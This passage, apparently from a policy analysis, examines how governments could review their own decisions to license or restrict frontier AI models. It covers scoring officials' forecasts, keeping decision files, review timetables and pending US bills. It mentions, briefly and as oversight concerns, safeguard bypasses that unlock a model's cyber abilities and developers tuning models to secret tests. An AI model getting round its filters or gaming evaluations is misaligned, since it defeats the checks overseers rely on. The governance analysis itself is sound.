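| Someone demonstrates a bypass that opens most of the model's cyber abilities within 60 days | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| The developer needs more than two weeks to block a known bypass | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

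The squared differences add up to 0.49, so the Brier score is 0.49 / 3, or 0.163.

An official cannot expect to improve their score by exaggerating. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance expects a score of 0.21 after saying 70%, and a worse score of 0.30 after claiming to be certain. This matters in an agency where officials might otherwise overstate a danger to win an argument.

Three forecasts are weak evidence of skill. If the official's probabilities were correct, the expected score would be 0.203, so the 0.163 was partly luck. If all three outcomes had been reversed, the official would have scored 0.43. A reviewer needs dozens of forecasts and should compare the score with that of a simple rule, such as always predicting the past frequency. Officials who forecast only easy questions will score well without knowing much.

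The wording must also be precise. "Similar test scores", for example, needs a named test and a margin. Many forecasts, such as the chance of an attack if the government allows release, will depend on the decision. If the government refuses release, nobody can score that forecast, which is the selective labels problem again. Officials should therefore also forecast events they can check whatever they decide, such as a rival's release date or a laboratory test result.

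Forecasts of catastrophe mostly fail these conditions. Suppose one official gives each new model a 1% chance of causing a disaster and another gives it 0.1%. If a model causes none, their Brier scores are almost identical, at 0.0001 and 0.000001. If the two estimates were equally likely at the start and the risk stayed the same, it would take about 250 models without a disaster to make the lower estimate ten times as likely as the higher one. The Brier score also barely penalises an official who calls a disaster impossible. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of zero has an expected score of 0.0100, compared with 0.0099 for a forecast of 1%.

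A forecaster's good record on short-term questions is some evidence of useful habits, such as looking up past frequencies and changing one's mind when the facts change. It is weak evidence that the forecaster can predict catastrophes, because forecasters get no feedback on those predictions and the causes may be new. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included superforecasters, who have excellent records on short-term questions. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among experts on AI risk. When the institute later checked the short-term questions, it found little relation between participants' accuracy on them and their estimates of the long-term risks.

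Small errors can also be hard to see in the short term and grow over time. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two later models exceeded both trends. In six months, task length would grow 1.7 times at the slower rate and 2.4 times at the faster one, a difference that might not show up in a noisy test. In two years, it would grow 8 times or 34 times. AISI did not present its trends as forecasts, but an official who used one as a forecast could look accurate for months and still be badly wrong about the risk.

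A reviewer can at least score an official's forecasts of some of the steps that would lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the official regularly gives such steps a 60% chance and only 30% of them happen. If the official estimates the chance of a serious attack by multiplying the probabilities of four such steps, the result will be 13%, while the corrected figure is 0.8%, one-sixteenth as high. The correction works only if the steps in an attack resemble the ones the reviewer has scored. The reviewer would still have to guess how much damage the attack would do.

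## Designing a review procedure for frontier model decisions

Most ways of judging a past decision depend on what officials did when they made it. For example, nobody can retest a model that the developer has deleted, or score a forecast that officials never wrote down. A government that wants to learn from its licensing decisions therefore has to plan the reviews before it makes the decisions. Several governments are already required to review their existing rules, with mixed results.

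### Existing duties to review rules

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, recommended in 2014 that agencies plan the later review of a rule while they are still writing it. It also recommended that, where resources allow, the reviewers not be the people who write or enforce the rule. In 2021 it added that rules may need more frequent review in fields where technology changes quickly. Agencies are free to ignore this advice, but the Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 requires them to review, within ten years, rules that significantly affect many small businesses.

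Under Britain's Small Business, Enterprise and Employment Act 2015, ministers who make regulations affecting business must either include a clause requiring a published review within five years or explain why such a clause would be inappropriate. The review must cover how far the regulations have achieved their objectives and whether less burdensome measures would achieve them too.

Article 112 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on possible improvements to the supervision system by August 2028 and on the act as a whole by August 2029, and repeat both reports every four years. It must propose amendments where necessary. But Article 112 does not require it to re-examine individual decisions, such as a request under Article 93 to withdraw a model.

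A duty to review does not guarantee that anything changes. In 2007 the Government Accountability Office examined reviews of rules at nine US agencies. Legally required reviews most often ended with no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. Agencies probably choose to review rules they already want to change, so this doesn't show that voluntary reviews are better. In Britain the Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, has complained that departments fail to produce many required reviews. The main reports under Article 112 of the EU AI Act are not due until 2028, so their effect is unknown.

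A single decision is also harder to review than a rule. Reviewers can compare thousands of journeys before and after a speed limit takes effect, but the restriction of Fable 5 gives them only one case to study. They can still observe the speed limit's effects five years later, whereas a developer may delete a model's logs after 30 days. A review of one decision also concerns a few identifiable officials and one company, who may use lawyers to contest it.

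Officials can also apply a bad rule correctly. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, officials could handle every case properly and still never assess the most harmful models. The bill would require officials to review the threshold every two years, but would only let them raise it. Reviews of individual decisions should therefore inform the review of the rules, and officials need the power to tighten or loosen a rule.

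### The decision file

Officials should complete the decision file before they announce a decision. For an urgent restriction, a single page with the main reasons and forecasts is enough at first, and the rest can follow within 72 hours.

| Contents of the file | Use in a later review |
|---|---|
| The exact model and its filters, which the developer archives | Retests |
| All test results, with dates, budgets and the names of the testers | Finding out whether officials relied on a weak test |
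| The options that officials considered, including lighter measures | Comparing the decision with realistic alternatives |
| The assumed costs of a false approval and a false refusal | Separating political choices from mistakes about facts |
| At least five forecasts, with probabilities and dates | Scoring |
| Objections from staff, and a log of contacts with companies and other agencies | Finding missing evidence and outside pressure |
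| The evidence that would lead officials to lift or tighten the decision | Checking whether they acted when it appeared |

For models that act as agents, the test results must include a log of every step. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, gives the example of an agent booking a flight. A tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight could miss a huge mistake it made along the way.

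To prove later that nobody has rewritten the file, the authority can publish a cryptographic hash of it on the day of the decision. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing a single word would produce a different code. Nobody can work out the contents from the code, so the authority can publish a hash even if the file is classified.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and it would require part of such a file for each of these orders. The Secretary would have to state the facts and main reasons in writing, describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, and set criteria for lifting the order. Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which gave no basis for the restrictions, would have failed this standard. But the bill doesn't require an order to include forecasts or rejected alternatives.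 It also requires a technical assessment only if the Secretary has already published methods that bear on the finding, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not publishing any.

A detailed file gives critics more to attack. Officials who fear this may replace forecasts with vague warnings, or refuse a model because nobody is likely to prove the refusal wrong. Reviewers can reduce this fear by scoring the office's forecasts as a whole and keeping the scores out of individual appraisals. They should also criticise a missing forecast more severely than a wrong one.

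The FRONTIER Act could make private assessors defensive too. It would license organisations to check developers. An assessor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Assessors would therefore be safest listing every conceivable weakness in every report, which would make the serious warnings hard to find.

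### Approvals, refusals and everything in between

A review authority that picks its own cases will mostly pick decisions that ended in scandal, and few of those will be refusals. With ten frontier models a year, it can review every decision. Its register should list each model from the developer's first contact with the government, so that it includes models that developers withdrew or changed after a phone call.

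Each entry also needs a clear outcome. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes a closed set of five: release, release with conditions, limited deployment, a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence, and restriction under a named legal power. Officials would give written reasons for each decision. Under this scheme, the White House would have had to record its request about GPT-5.6 as a limited deployment and explain it. A register for ex post review needs two more outcomes, one for when the developer withdraws the model and one for when the authority runs out of time.

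De Mooy would also publish yearly statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. These figures would reveal an authority that never refuses anything or always takes the maximum time, though with ten models a year they could not establish an error rate.

The FDA has recently gone further and published its refusals. When it declines to approve a drug application as it stands, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems. It long treated these letters as confidential, so the public had to rely on what companies disclosed. In 2015 Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases and found the releases covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. Thirty-two of the letters called for a new clinical trial, and in 13 of those cases no press release mentioned it.

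In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 rejection letters for drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, for applications that were pending or withdrawn, and promised to publish new letters promptly. In most of these letters the FDA invites the company to try again, so they are closer to delays than to final refusals. Even so, researchers can now examine the FDA's reasons for turning down a drug and follow what happened to it.

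An AI authority could likewise start with letters on models that it first restricted and later allowed. The developer of such a model has less to lose from publication, and the worst flaws should no longer be exploitable. Letters on models still off the market could follow after a few months, without the details of any working bypass.

The main danger of publishing reasons is that developers will tune their next model to the test. De Mooy points to export controls on encryption, under which the government published the key lengths that mattered but kept its assessment methods secret. An AI authority could likewise keep its test tasks secret but publish the standard, for instance that a model must not enable an untrained person to break into a hospital network. It should also replace the tasks regularly. If models that passed the old tasks fail new ones of the same difficulty, reviewers have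 evidence of gaming.

### A timetable for reviews

| Review | Main questions | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days after a restriction, refusal or delay; 30 days after an approval | Is the file complete? Does a quick repeat of the main test give the same result? Would a lighter measure work? | The decision itself |
| Six months after the decision | What do retests, incidents, rival models and users' losses show? Which forecasts came true? | Tests, conditions and the length of delays |
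| Every two years, for all decisions together | Are there patterns in the mistakes? Are the thresholds right? | The rules, or a proposal to the legislature |

The first review comes early partly to avoid outcome bias, and earliest for restrictions because the harm they do grows daily. Commerce's controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a review after 30 days could not have shortened them. Reviewers could have asked on day 10 whether Anthropic had a filter ready to test and whether Mythos 5 needed to be offline at all.

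Six months is a suitable time for the second review. Open-weight models have recently taken roughly four to seven months to match the cyber abilities of closed ones, so a comparable open-weight model will often have just appeared. Incident reports also arrive late, in one 2026 case after about four months.

By then the model may already be out of date. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5.6 to the public in July and its next flagship in September. Reviewing an obsolete model does little for its customers, but officials will apply the same kinds of tests and safeguards to its successors. If one developer's filter blocked 99% of attacks in testing but only 70% in use, the authority can be more skeptical when the next developer reports 99%.

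Twenty decisions are far too few to estimate the risk of a disaster, but with five forecasts in each file, the two-year review would have 100 forecasts to score. If officials gave 30 of these events a 70% chance, about 21 should have happened. If only 15 did, bad luck would be an unlikely explanation, because well-calibrated officials would do that badly only about 2% of the time if the events were independent. Forecasts about the same model will often be right or wrong together, so reviewers should treat the result with more caution than the 2% figure suggests.

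Authorities in different countries could also share their files, which would show where one country had delayed a model that another allowed. Sharing would add few new models to the review, because the authorities all examine the same ones.

### Reviewers and secret evidence

The Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has the most relevant expertise in the US government outside the intelligence agencies, but it should not lead the reviews because its own tests contributed to some of the decisions. It would also have struggled to lead them in late 2026.

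On 8 November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute was standing in. The centre received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had stopped publishing its research. Congress has not formally authorised the centre, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

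Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics worry that political pressure could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money and prominence. Both could happen, but the first concern is more serious for ex post review because the White House itself made the request that limited GPT-5.6.

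Reviews need enough funding to cover retests, which are expensive. Testing four models on 100 tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 4,000 attempts. At AISI's estimate of about $85 for a long attempt, this would cost about $340,000. Ten such reviews a year would take about a third of CAISI's budget, not including the cost of analysing the results.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and determines which models meet it, so nobody else with the expertise can catch errors. It proposes that the Defense Department designate federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to make independent assessments before the government decides. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience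 with the agencies concerned, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The centres would also be a good source of technical help for ex post review, but they are more independent of developers than of the government. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the assessors and already gives them contracts. A centre that hopes to renew its contract may hesitate to report that the NSA was wrong.

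Officials in the same authority who took no part in the decision could sensibly do the first review, because they can start immediately. GAO could lead the later reviews and hire a research centre or a foreign institute to run the tests. GAO answers to Congress, but intelligence agencies have often resisted its requests for files, so the law would have to guarantee it access to the NSA's records. A second panel could decide a few cases again from the original file, to measure how inconsistent the decisions are.

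Companies' own reviews will not replace this work. CNA reported that, under the White House accord, each signatory will aim to have an independent board committee meet by 31 January 2027 to review the company's compliance. That committee can judge whether the company kept its promises, but it has no access to the government's reasons.

Secrecy is an obstacle to public review, but it need not prevent review altogether. Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation is a lawyer from outside government who has security clearance and reads secret files. The Home Secretary must lay the reviewer's reports before Parliament. A reviewer of AI licensing decisions could similarly publish a verdict and the reasons that are safe to disclose, and give a classified annex to the members of Congress who oversee intelligence. If the licensing authority wanted to remove a passage from the public report,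 someone outside the authority should decide whether the passage would help an attacker.

Such a report would answer some of the questions Congress is already asking. On 4 August, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four Democratic colleagues pressed the administration about its unpredictable oversight and its opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to the Office of Sen. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026).

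### Acting on the findings

Someone has to be responsible for answering each finding. The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for developers that would also suit a government. When a licensed assessor recommends corrective action, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do. The assessor then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether this is enough, and the government receives a summary and the opinion within 30 days of the original report. The head of an AI authority could answer review findings under the same procedure and deadlines, with the final opinion going to Congress.

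Each new decision file should also list the open findings from earlier reviews and explain how officials dealt with them. This requires no new rule, and it reminds officials of earlier mistakes they might repeat.

Deadlines for reviewers also need consequences. De Mooy writes that a "transparency obligation that carries no consequence is a suggestion". If the government failed to report, she would first require notice to an inspector general or Congress and a public log of any exemptions. If the failures continued, the framework would expire unless the legislature renewed it.

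Letting the framework expire when reports are overdue is risky, because an administration that disliked the framework could end it by refusing to report. A narrower consequence would be safer. If the first review of a restriction is overdue, the restriction should end unless the head of the authority renews it personally and in writing. If the review of an approval is overdue, the matter should go to the congressional committees that oversee the authority, because withdrawing the model would punish its developer and users for the government's delay.

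### The US bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) turns one part of an earlier draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. That draft is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. A third proposal, the American AI Security Act, would come closest to formal licensing. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November.

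| Proposal | Decision on release | Reasons or reports | Later review or expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | NSA review of 30 days, with a possible 30 more | NSA recommendations to the developer | None in press accounts |
| Great American AI Act draft | Left to the developer | Public summaries of audit findings | Yearly report to Congress; testing centre expires after three years |
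| FRONTIER Act | Left to the developer, unless the Commerce Secretary issues an emergency order | Written basis for each order | Assessments of the largest developers at least every six months |
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Agencies decide after an outside assessment | Published criteria for trusted partners | Outside check comes before the decision |
| De Mooy's criteria | Fixed maximum period, then release by default | Written reasons for every outcome | Appeal, yearly statistics and possible expiry |

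The American AI Security Act would give the NSA full access to a model, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. The agency would check whether the model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, MeriTalk reports. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government.

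The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay, but 60 days is a third of a six-month lead over open-weight rivals. The NSA would also have to review a model again after each substantial modification, so a developer that made one every two months could have a model under review almost continuously.

Release by default also benefits reviewers. If the NSA missed a deadline because it was short of staff, the model would reach the public without anyone having judged it safe. Data on such models would suffer less from selective labels than data on models the NSA cleared. This would not hold if the NSA ran out of time mainly on difficult models, so the decision file should record the cause of every missed deadline.

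A model could go on sale just as testers discover something alarming. The NSA might guard against this by issuing a sweeping recommendation on the last day, whatever it had found. It would be better to combine the American AI Security Act with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, so that the model would go on sale when the review period ended unless the Commerce Secretary made a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. Orders under the FRONTIER Act can also lapse or be set aside, whereas press accounts of the American AI Security Act describe no appeal against a recommendation.

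The FRONTIER Act is strongest on new evidence about developers. If an assessor concludes its earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it would have seven days to tell the government. The Commerce Department could also order a fresh assessment to check an earlier finding. The largest developers and their assessors would have to keep the reports and supporting material for at least five years, long enough for two rounds of the two-year review. However, each of these developers would choose its own assessor from the licensed organisations. The pollution experiment in Gujarat suggests assigning assessors at random would produce more honest reports.

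The bill would require one yearly report giving Congress anonymised information about safety incidents and another from GAO on the market for assessors. Neither would cover the government's own decisions. Congress could add a sentence to the bill asking GAO to also examine every emergency order and every case in which the Secretary considered an order but decided against it.

The bill's definitions could also distort a later judgement of marginal risk. They exclude the risk from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model (a general-purpose model such as Claude or GPT). A reviewer who followed this exclusion would compare a new model with libraries and websites and ignore what rival models already offered. This could make a refusal to license the model look justified even though attackers could already get the same information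 from rival models.

The Great American AI Act draft would give the testing centre a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, ten times its current budget. The centre would publish summaries of audit findings and its responses to them, which is an important part of review. But no government could use information that a developer shared with the centre under these provisions to regulate the activity described. This restriction would encourage developers to be open, and could also stop officials from tightening the terms for a model after the developer disclosed that the model's safeguards had failed.

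The centre's legal basis would expire three years after the draft became law. That would force Congress to decide whether the centre was worth keeping, but only one two-year review would be finished by then. Decisions made in the last six months of that period would not reach their second review unless Congress renewed the centre in time.

The draft's most useful precedent for AI licensing is in its chapter on jobs. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the Labor Department would have to publish yearly employment forecasts for at least 15 occupations sensitive to AI, looking two, four and eight years ahead. The department would give each forecast as a range, periodically score the forecasts' accuracy, and keep all the forecasts and scores in a public archive. The summary describes no similar duty for forecasts about dangerous models. Congress could require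 such forecasts on the same terms, with a classified section for any that would reveal a weakness.
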